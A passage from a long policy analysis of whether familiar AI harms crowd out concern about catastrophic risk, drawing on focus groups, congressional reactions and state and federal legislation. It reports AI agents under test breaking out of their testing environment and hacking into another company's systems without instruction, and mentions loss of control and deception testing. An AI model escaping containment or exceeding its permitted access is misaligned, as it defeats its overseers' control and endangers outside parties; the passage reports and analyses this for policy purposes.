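Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also scored highly. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six.

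The weapons of mass destruction theme had a middling score, even though it also concerns death on a huge scale. Trippenbach and colleagues think global tension probably raised the score, and the theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Still, like the success of *The Day After*, the score suggests that people do not recoil from every mention of mass death.

The ranking of the themes does not show how many people each one would move to act. Someone who finds a message on extinction fairly persuasive will still rank it last if the other three messages shown with it are more persuasive. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the subject with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the most compelling message might lead few people to write to Congress.

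The test also does not show whether hearing about small harms changes the response to large ones, but the existing answers could be used to find out, at least over a few minutes. Because the messages appeared at random, some people saw several about jobs and children before they first saw one about extinction, while others saw one about extinction early. If the first group chose the extinction messages less often, hearing about small harms would have weakened the response to large ones.

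### Adding a real incident

Campaigners who start with familiar harms hope to earn people's trust before raising catastrophic risks. Engagious, a message-testing firm, tried this in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and August.

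In July, people disliked what AI was doing to jobs, children and privacy, but they still saw the catastrophic risks as conjecture. The script relied on warnings from the company leaders, which did not convince conservatives.

For August the firm replaced the warnings with a plain account of the break-in at Hugging Face. People no longer saw the talk of catastrophe as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, though the new script already included an admission that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film.

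This result is hard to reconcile with either the complacency view or its most hopeful rival. After living with AI scams and fakes for more than three years, the participants could still be shocked. But their dislike of these familiar harms did not lead to concern about catastrophic risks until an incident resembled the larger danger.

The evidence is thin, however. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" without giving figures, and a handful of focus groups cannot represent the country. The August script also dropped the company leaders, mentioned science fiction openly and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. No group heard about the break-in without first hearing about jobs and children, so the familiar harms may have prepared people for it or made no difference. The firm was also looking for a narrative that would win support for safety rules,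 and it judged the arguments in a rival, optimistic script to be weak. An independent pollster could cheaply resolve much of this uncertainty by telling half of a large sample only about the break-in.

### Congress and the companies react

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of its kind. If small harms had dulled people's response to larger ones, an incident in which no one was hurt should have drawn little attention.

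Two members of Congress introduced a bill the day after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation. He called the company's decisions "reckless" and, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), cited recent warnings of extinction in support of his inquiry. On the same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

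Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that the break-in was the hearing's central example and that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told the senators that such incidents were "our warning shots" and that next time people might not be so lucky. He was asking them to see the break-in as a disaster that almost happened. In Dillon and Tinsley's research, this interpretation made people more careful.

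Another witness described an attacker who used AI to try to get into the control systems of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A near miss like this can reassure people that ordinary precautions work, but the same witness said many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

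The senators were alarmed but did not all favor the same policy. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, wanted stronger safeguards but thought China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, felt caught between the two dangers. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet and social media so severely, would let rogue agents run loose at home. Hawley applied a rule from everyday commerce, saying, "if you break it, you pay for it." The familiar rule helped him address an unfamiliar danger, but it works only if people survive to pay and be paid.

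Altman called the OpenAI breakout the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and said the company had paused training. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also broken out of tests. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development.

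Scott Alexander collected these reactions in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He found Altman's surprise hard to understand, because Altman knew the arguments about AI risk and should have expected something like this. Alexander concluded that most people will not accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives, which is partly good news because they then start paying attention. If even the head of OpenAI needed an example before he felt the danger, Wiener's unavailability heuristic affects experts as well as the public. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Alexander expects no such warning from a true superintelligence.

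### Warnings from Anthropic staff

On 8 September, seven weeks after the announcement, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

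According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that their researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a rival would otherwise move faster, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

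Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and then published a plan to keep building.

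Staff who say the risk is large and stay in their jobs have not become complacent in their beliefs, though their behaviour is harder to judge. NASA's managers accepted burned O-rings because they had come to think the risk was small, whereas Hubinger says the risk from AI is large. Competition explains why Anthropic continues better than habit does, since its leaders think that stopping alone would give the lead to someone less careful. But an outsider who saw only what the company built might not be able to tell whether competition or habit was the reason.

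Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Amodei and others had been giving warnings like Coxon's for years, and attributes the reaction to Coxon's tone and timing. Senators from both parties responded within two days. Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who has campaigned for America to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails.

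Hawley's investigation and Van Hollen's request also came two days after the resignation. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) attributed the lawmakers' actions to Coxon as well as to the break-in. The delay since July may have had another cause, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its investigation of the break-in only on 26 August. But the break-in and Coxon's alarm seem to have had more effect together than either would have had separately. The break-in gave people a reason to believe Coxon, whom newspapers could interview.

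The size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence against the idea that people had stopped paying attention to such warnings. By 13 September his thread had 169 million views, which paddo calculates was 28 times the number for Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research who resigned in 2024 and criticised the company's priorities. But Coxon's language was more dramatic, and the view count includes people who scrolled past in disbelief.

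### Reasons for shrugging

Not everyone was alarmed, and the arguments of people who were not may reveal whether experience of small harms had calmed them. Casey Newton, the technology journalist who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained in late July that few people seemed ready to face the implications of the break-in. When he posted about it on the social network Bluesky, the hostile replies mostly made one of three arguments:

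- The break-in was a marketing stunt, to make OpenAI's models look powerful. Newton thought this ridiculous, since the company had lost control of its models for days and the police were involved.
- AI agents have no intentions, so there is nothing to fear. Newton replied that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them.
- The models were only imitating the hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. Newton accepted that this might be partly true, but found it more worrying if so.

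These people distrusted AI companies and their claims. None of them argued that schools and banks had coped with AI so far. Higgins (2026) makes a similar case at greater length in his October essay *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He thinks OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly, that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server, and that journalists then repeated "AI company ad copy". He also notes that METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. That is a reasonable complaint, because outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for much of what they knew.

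Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, used the distraction argument against Coxon, writing that AI already causes harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. He still defended Coxon against attacks on his character, and valued Coxon's posts for showing what people inside the companies think. Marcus has criticised AI companies for years, so it would be hard to call him complacent about AI in general.

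The economist Tyler Cowen came closest to the reasoning described in the near-miss experiments. He took comfort from how little harm the break-in did, and he began a column by saying that some people were taking it "in very dramatic fashion", according to the extract in Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to a patient who hears that he has early cancer, notices only a mild cough and decides that cancer is not so bad. Alexander argues that people already know how harmful hacking can be and that AI keeps getting better at it, so the damage done in one early case adds little to what they know.

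Cowen's point has some force, but how much depends on what someone believed beforehand. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that 1 percent or 20 percent of AI break-ins would be serious. One harmless break-in should move her from 50–50 to about 55–45 in favour of the milder view, and lower her estimate of the chance that the next one will be serious from 10.5 to 9.5 percent. If she had always been sure that break-ins would happen, she should be slightly reassured. If she had thought there was only an even chance that AI would ever break in, her overall estimate of a serious break-in should rise from about 5 percent to 9.5 percent.

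By this reasoning, the event should have alarmed the sceptics and slightly calmed people like Yudkowsky and Soares. But the calculation assumes that the share of serious cases stays the same as AI improves, and Alexander's main objection is that it will not.

Cowen has also challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip-maker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, which matters far more to investors than a chance of extinction. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end, so investors' calm is poor evidence that the danger is small.

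### An ordinary company that cut corners

A third group took the break-in seriously without being awed by the models. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) treats the break-in as a failure by people and argues that OpenAI described its own carelessness in a way that advertised its products. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to promote them. Security experts were receptive to her view that people had failed, and one called the break-in a containment failure "with the safeties turned off".

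Klonick worries that fear of an unstoppable machine leads Congress to the wrong remedies, such as an off switch for models. She would require companies to report incidents, let independent auditors check how they contain models during tests, meet security standards for those tests and pay for harm they cause to outsiders. These rules would not "require anyone to believe the models are about to go rogue", only to believe that AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners.

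Defenders of the complacency view fear that people will come to see AI as an ordinary regulated product. The person in this case largely sees it that way, but she wants new rules for what happens inside AI companies, which most existing and proposed AI laws do not cover. People can therefore see a company as ordinary without becoming complacent about it. The weakness of her approach is its limited scope. Audits and liability could have prevented this break-in and would reduce the chance of a worse one, but someone who expects a superintelligence would not think them enough.

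### Had small harms dulled the signal?

Some signs suggest that people had not grown used to small AI harms. Legislators of both parties treated a break-in that hurt nobody as a warning of worse to come, so AI accidents still had what Slovic called signal value. The focus groups in August were shocked, and polls after the break-in do not show the public losing interest in the danger.

The dismissive reactions look more like people getting used to warnings than getting used to harms. People had heard for years that each new model was astonishing or terrifying, often from the companies selling it, and some had learned to discount such claims. Yudkowsky and Soares described something similar in the Lemoine effect, where false alarms discredit later warnings. If so, reminding people about fraud and deepfakes would not help someone who thinks the break-in was an advertisement, but an investigation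 that OpenAI did not control might.

Everyday use of AI may also make people less alert to large risks. Axios describes a manager who uses a chatbot to search the web and improve emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes poor, and does not see what the fuss is about. A researcher at Anthropic, by contrast, spends all day with models that the public has not yet seen. The manager is judging frontier AI by the chatbot she uses. She could make this mistake even if nobody had ever used AI for fraud, because it comes from the tool's modest usefulness.

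Another possibility is that most people never heard about the break-in. Most of the people in the August focus groups had not heard of it weeks after OpenAI announced it. They may have been paying little attention to technology news over the summer, or stories about AI misbehaving may no longer stand out, which would be the habituation that the complacency view describes. To tell which explanation is right, pollsters would need to know how many people had heard of comparable AI stories in 2023, and to ask what people thought of the break-in when they first saw the headline.

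The break-in is a poor test of how smaller harms affect people's response to large risks, because there was no comparison group. Every country with advanced AI agents in 2026 had already experienced several years of AI scams and fakes. If the break-in had been the public's first bad experience with AI, Congress might have reacted far more strongly, or it might have reacted less because nobody would have prepared the proposals or formed the coalitions. It would be more useful to compare how victims of AI fraud and similar people who had never encountered it reacted to the same report of the break-in.

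### Attention after the headlines

Concern that lasts a few weeks does not help much with a danger that may take years to arrive. Company leaders stayed interested into the winter. More than four months after the break-in, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence and Anthropic delayed a training run, which costs money. But both companies also had new models, a public quarrel over safety and plans to sell shares to the public, so it is hard to know how much of this the break-in caused.

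There is less evidence about the public. Opinion polls from the autumn measure concern about AI in general, which people can feel even if they have forgotten the Hugging Face incident. Higgins was still arguing about the incident in late October, but he wrote for readers who already followed the subject. A useful poll would ask every month whether people remember an AI system breaking into another company and whether they think it could happen again.

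In late November, Gyges took comfort from the absence of a second big incident. Two months earlier, Liu reports, Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, was concerned that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public. If so, companies could have had incidents during those four quiet months that newspapers didn't report.

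## What legislators have regulated

Laws are dated, which makes them easier to study than public attention. If dealing with deepfakes and fraud uses up legislators' time and concern, the places that regulate those harms most should neglect catastrophic risk, but if it prepares legislators to deal with larger risks, those places should go on to regulate frontier models. Most of the evidence comes from the American states, because Congress has passed little on AI. Its best-known AI law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

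### Counting the laws

American states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, up from 99 the year before. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts them by what they require:

| What the law does | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 |
| Requires nothing of anyone (for example, sets up a study group) | 27 |
| Places duties on private companies, other than frontier safety | 26 |
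| Regulates only the government's own use of AI | 22 |
| Places safety duties on developers of frontier models | 2 |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two frontier laws, make up 1.4 percent of the total. The share is also small under other trackers' definitions of an AI law. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* analyses 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, of which two would be less than 1 percent.

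The pattern continued in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, of which 14 dealt with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. None of the 109 was a full frontier law. The Illinois legislature had passed one that was not yet in force, and Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at frontier companies but required nothing else of those companies.

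The number of laws is a poor measure of priorities, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look that small harms crowd out large ones. Each state writes its own criminal code, so banning one type of deepfake nationwide takes fifty laws. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most of them are in California, so a single California law reaches most of the industry. A frontier law can also take much more work to pass. SB 53 ended what The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as a years-long lobbying battle. Following particular bills and the people who wrote them is a better test.

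### Liability after the event

Some legislation on ordinary harms treats AI as a product that can injure its users. The clearest example in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced at the end of September 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois. Courts have disagreed over whether software is a product or a service, and a company can sometimes defeat a product claim by arguing that it only provides a service. The bill would settle this for AI systems by classifying them as products, and it would give people a federal right to sue. A claimant could win by showing, for example, that a defective design or the developer's failure to warn of a danger caused the harm. State attorneys general could also sue.

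Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it. For example, parents might sue a company whose chatbot encouraged their teenage son to hurt himself, and the company might have to pay after a court examines the chatbot's design. A company that expects to pay in such cases has a reason to test its chatbot more carefully before releasing it.

Liability prevents much less when the harm exceeds what the company is worth, as Jonathan Wiener argued. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to make $10 billion from releasing a model. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of doing $200 billion of damage, the company should expect to pay $20 billion on average, so it will hold the model back. Now suppose the risk is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The average cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times the profit. But the company cannot lose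 more than it is worth, so its own average loss is at most $1 billion, and it still expects to make money by releasing the model.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. When a small accident reveals that a company risked a much larger one, courts would add punitive damages for the larger accident, even though it did not happen. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe could bankrupt them or destroy the courts. The proposal depends on dangerous systems causing small accidents first, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

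The European Union requires checks on lifts and medical devices before companies can sell them, and it built its AI Act on the same model. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and contained no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for the makers of those models, including assessing large-scale risks from the most capable ones. These additions extended an ordinary product law to some catastrophic risks before it had taken effect. Because the EU had not yet enforced the rules on hiring software, ChatGPT explains the change better than experience with enforcement does.

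### California's two attempts

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first American bill, state or federal, to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

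| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Companies must write one and submit it to the attorney general | Companies must write one and publish it |
| Liability | New liability for "critical harms" that a model causes or materially enables | Penalties only for breaking the law's own rules |
| Shutdown | Companies must be able to shut their models down fully | No such duty |
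| Cloud providers | Must monitor customers who develop AI | No such duty |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million |

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. This is an argument about complacency, but the complacency he feared would come from a law rather than from experience with small harms.

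However, SB 53 also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them. It partly addresses Newsom's objection, since the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced that a state department would recommend updates to the law every year. The larger change was that SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance to SB 1047 in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. SB 53 dropped the most contentious provisions, and leading companies already published much of what it required.

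Experts also gave Newsom a case for signing. After the veto, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academics, recommended more transparency in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that disclosure is meant to supply the information that later policy needs. Newsom's office presented the law, which had little to do with deepfakes or fraud, as "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while the industry continued to innovate.

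What legislators could get past the companies and Newsom himself explains which AI bills became law in 2024 and 2025 better than any change in how worried he was. In the weeks before the 2024 veto, he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, several of them on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, then a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. The 2024 signings and veto alone would suggest that familiar harms had pushed catastrophic risk aside, while the 2025 signings alone might suggest the reverse.

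The law also sets a low bar for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Societies recover from much worse. But the law covers some of the ways a far larger disaster might start, including help with making weapons and a model "evading the control" of its developer. Its greater weakness is that companies decide what goes in their own safety plans. A company that planned badly and described its plan honestly would meet most of its obligations.

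### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes. In March 2026 she signed amendments that narrowed its main duties to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026*. The final version follows California's approach and no longer bars risky releases.

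Illinois went further than either state by requiring yearly audits by outside experts from 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI endorsed the law after opposing similar efforts elsewhere. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states had enacted their laws by October.

Frontier laws did become stronger over time, but each built on the previous one. California showed that companies could tolerate having to publish safety plans, and Illinois then required checks on those plans. This is good evidence that modest rules on catastrophic risk can lead to stricter ones, but little evidence about whether deepfake laws can.

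Legislators have sometimes borrowed from frontier AI laws when regulating familiar harms. In July 2026, Californian legislators were considering a bill that would require companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them, a requirement similar to a frontier safety plan. If they had drawn only on older consumer laws, they might have proposed just a warning label.

### The attempts to override the states

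In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the federal budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise but abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Tennessee had recently banned the use of AI to copy a singer's voice without permission.

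If the moratorium had passed, California and New York probably could not have enforced the frontier laws they enacted later that year. People defending state laws on familiar harms therefore helped make laws on catastrophic risk possible, and few of them needed to worry about catastrophe to do so. This is better evidence for the optimistic view than any change in legislators' beliefs, because it is easy to see how the vote allowed the later laws.

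In December 2025 Republicans also dropped an override of state AI laws from the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes a campaign group crediting a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. The group's president said Americans wanted safeguards for "kids, workers, and families", which are again familiar concerns.

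After these defeats the Trump administration treated child safety separately from other AI regulation. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, but its plan for a national law exempted rules on child safety and data centres. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House's March 2026 framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. It would not let them regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

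The administration spared child safety laws while going after the kind of law that addresses catastrophic risk. Its stated reason has some force, since American states have always policed fraud and protected children, whereas fifty different sets of rules for training one model could be hard to follow. But the exemptions also had an obvious political use, because parents whose own laws were safe would have less reason to defend anyone else's. Exempting laws on familiar harms could therefore weaken frontier regulation by depriving its campaigners of allies, even if no one became less worried about catastrophe.

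It is unclear how much the exemptions changed what states did. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, down from 39 a year earlier, and that more of the new laws concerned children, consumers and data centres. He thinks federal pressure may have contributed, but that child safety and data centres would have attracted attention anyway. States that stood to lose more broadband money were not obviously more cautious.

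In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the 269-page draft would let states keep regulating how people use AI but bar them for three years from regulating how companies build it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this restriction could override all three state frontier laws.

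Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced those laws with federal requirements on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification. OpenAI had argued for a similar bargain, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from adding their own, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

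People worried about catastrophic risk disagreed about such a trade. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its drafters narrowed the override. A federal rule covers the whole country, but it can also hold regulation at whatever Congress could agree on in 2026. The Illinois audits exist because a third state was free to go further than California.

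### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. The National Security Agency and other agencies develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The agency's director decides which models are capable enough for the order to cover.
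3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in this procedure authorises mandatory licensing. Even so, Cameron (2026) treated the order as a sharp change of policy in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting the heads of AI companies to attend.

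Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking ability. Until then, he writes, officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. They reconsidered after this demonstration of what a new model could do. Fraud and deepfakes had not persuaded them, and no disaster had occurred.

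They also responded to the kind of danger they already knew. The order's tests concern hacking, which the government has agencies, budgets and decades of experience to deal with. The procedure doesn't cover engineered pathogens or models that act against their makers' wishes. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven weeks later, no person had told them to. Familiarity with cyberattacks helped the government act on one dangerous ability, but may also have drawn its attention away from others.

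### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, pointed out that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

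Most of the work on the bill came before the break-in, though its date makes it look like a reaction. According to Capitol Releases, which collects statements from members of Congress, the sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the frontier-company section of their June draft and had narrowed its override of state laws. The break-in gave them a vivid argument for a text they already had, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

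The narrower override also won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, had been concerned about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The sponsors did not get a quick vote. On 16 September, Trahan was still urging House leaders to take up AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Two days earlier, Bullis had counted dozens of bills in both chambers, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

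Congress has moved much faster on deepfakes. The Senate passed a bill in January 2026 that would let victims of fake sexual images sue the people who made or shared them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). That does not show that deepfakes took the place of catastrophic risk, because almost nobody lobbies for the right to publish fake pornography of strangers, while companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars care a great deal about how Congress regulates their models. A bill to restrict election deepfakes, which also has opponents, had not advanced beyond its introduction by August.

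### China

China regulated familiar AI harms before catastrophic risks, and in much more detail. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes and other synthetic media, date from 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They require providers to verify users' identities and label material that could mislead people. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023, and in September 2025 China began to enforce detailed requirements for visible labels and hidden markers on AI-made content.

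China's government created a registry of algorithms for its 2022 rules on recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, and then required many providers of deepfake tools and chatbots to register too. This shows how regulating ordinary harms can give a government staff, forms and legal powers that it can apply to the next technology. But the officials running the registry have mainly wanted to control what people see and say, so their expertise may not carry over to dangers such as weapons.

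Official Chinese writing has also expressed concern about catastrophe. China's AI safety framework, which is guidance and not law, lists loss of control among the dangers. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

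Four years of regulating deepfakes evidently did not prevent the Party's journal from taking extinction seriously, but it is unclear whether the regulation encouraged it to. The essay appeared a few months after the break-in at Hugging Face and weeks after the heads of American companies called for a slower pace, so Chinese writers had plenty of other reasons to be alarmed. Party leaders can also publish a warning without limiting their own companies, and may find warnings useful when they want other countries to accept limits. A binding Chinese rule that made companies test models for loss of control would be much stronger evidence of concern than an essay.

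### Legislators who do both

MultiState's count of major AI actions, which include laws, regulations and executive orders, gives a rough check on whether the states that regulate AI most neglect frontier models. By the end of 2025, California had taken 38, Texas 16, Illinois and New York 15 each, and Utah 14. These five include all three states with frontier laws. The chance of that would be about one in 2,000 if frontier laws were spread randomly among the fifty states. The same five states lead the count when frontier laws are excluded.

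California and New York also passed the first laws on companion chatbots in 2025, the same year as their frontier AI laws. This fits poorly with the idea that passing one kind of law makes legislators less willing to pass the other.

This is still weak evidence that one kind of law leads to the other. California, New York and Illinois are large, rich states that regulate many things, and Democrats control all three. Texas and Utah have Republican legislatures and have not passed frontier laws, although Texas has taken more action on AI than New York. Party may therefore matter more than experience. Party does not explain everything, since Sarah Lightner, a Republican in Michigan, introduced a frontier bill in 2025 that would require yearly outside audits.

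Andrew Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, had earlier written New York's law on addictive social media feeds for children. His record fits the hope that legislators move from familiar harms to larger ones, but Wiener's does not, because SB 1047 began with weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure.

Hawley has responded to both current harms and catastrophic risk. In September 2025 he chaired a Senate hearing at which parents, including Adam Raine's father, described how chatbots had harmed their children. Within two weeks he introduced the AI LEAD Act. That same week, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Department of Energy for testing. The tests would look for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile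 powers, and a company that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

In September 2023, before the best-known chatbot deaths, Hawley and Blumenthal published a plan that combined licences for the most capable models with legal liability and protections for children. So although the order of events suggests that grieving parents led Hawley to catastrophic risk, he was already concerned about both it and harm to children. The hearing may still have given his colleagues a reason to care about AI companies' conduct, which would have made the testing bill easier to propose, but only they could say whether it did.

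Hawley's two bills also show that treating AI as a product can coexist with a stricter approach. Under the AI LEAD Act, a company could release a model and answer for it later, while under the evaluation bill it would have to submit to testing first. A senator who thought of AI only as an ordinary consumer product would have had little reason to write the evaluation bill, and Hawley evidently saw a need for both.

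The best argument that chatbot bills have displaced frontier bills is about legislators' time more than their beliefs. State legislators introduced more than 100 companion-chatbot bills in 2026, while only a handful of states considered new frontier bills. Many legislatures meet for just a few months a year, and a committee that spends its spring on chatbots and children may never take up frontier models, even if every member is worried about them. Committee calendars would help settle this. If frontier bills died without a hearing in the states that passed the most chatbot laws, chatbot bills probably displaced them. If they got hearings and lost, opposition is the more likely explanation.
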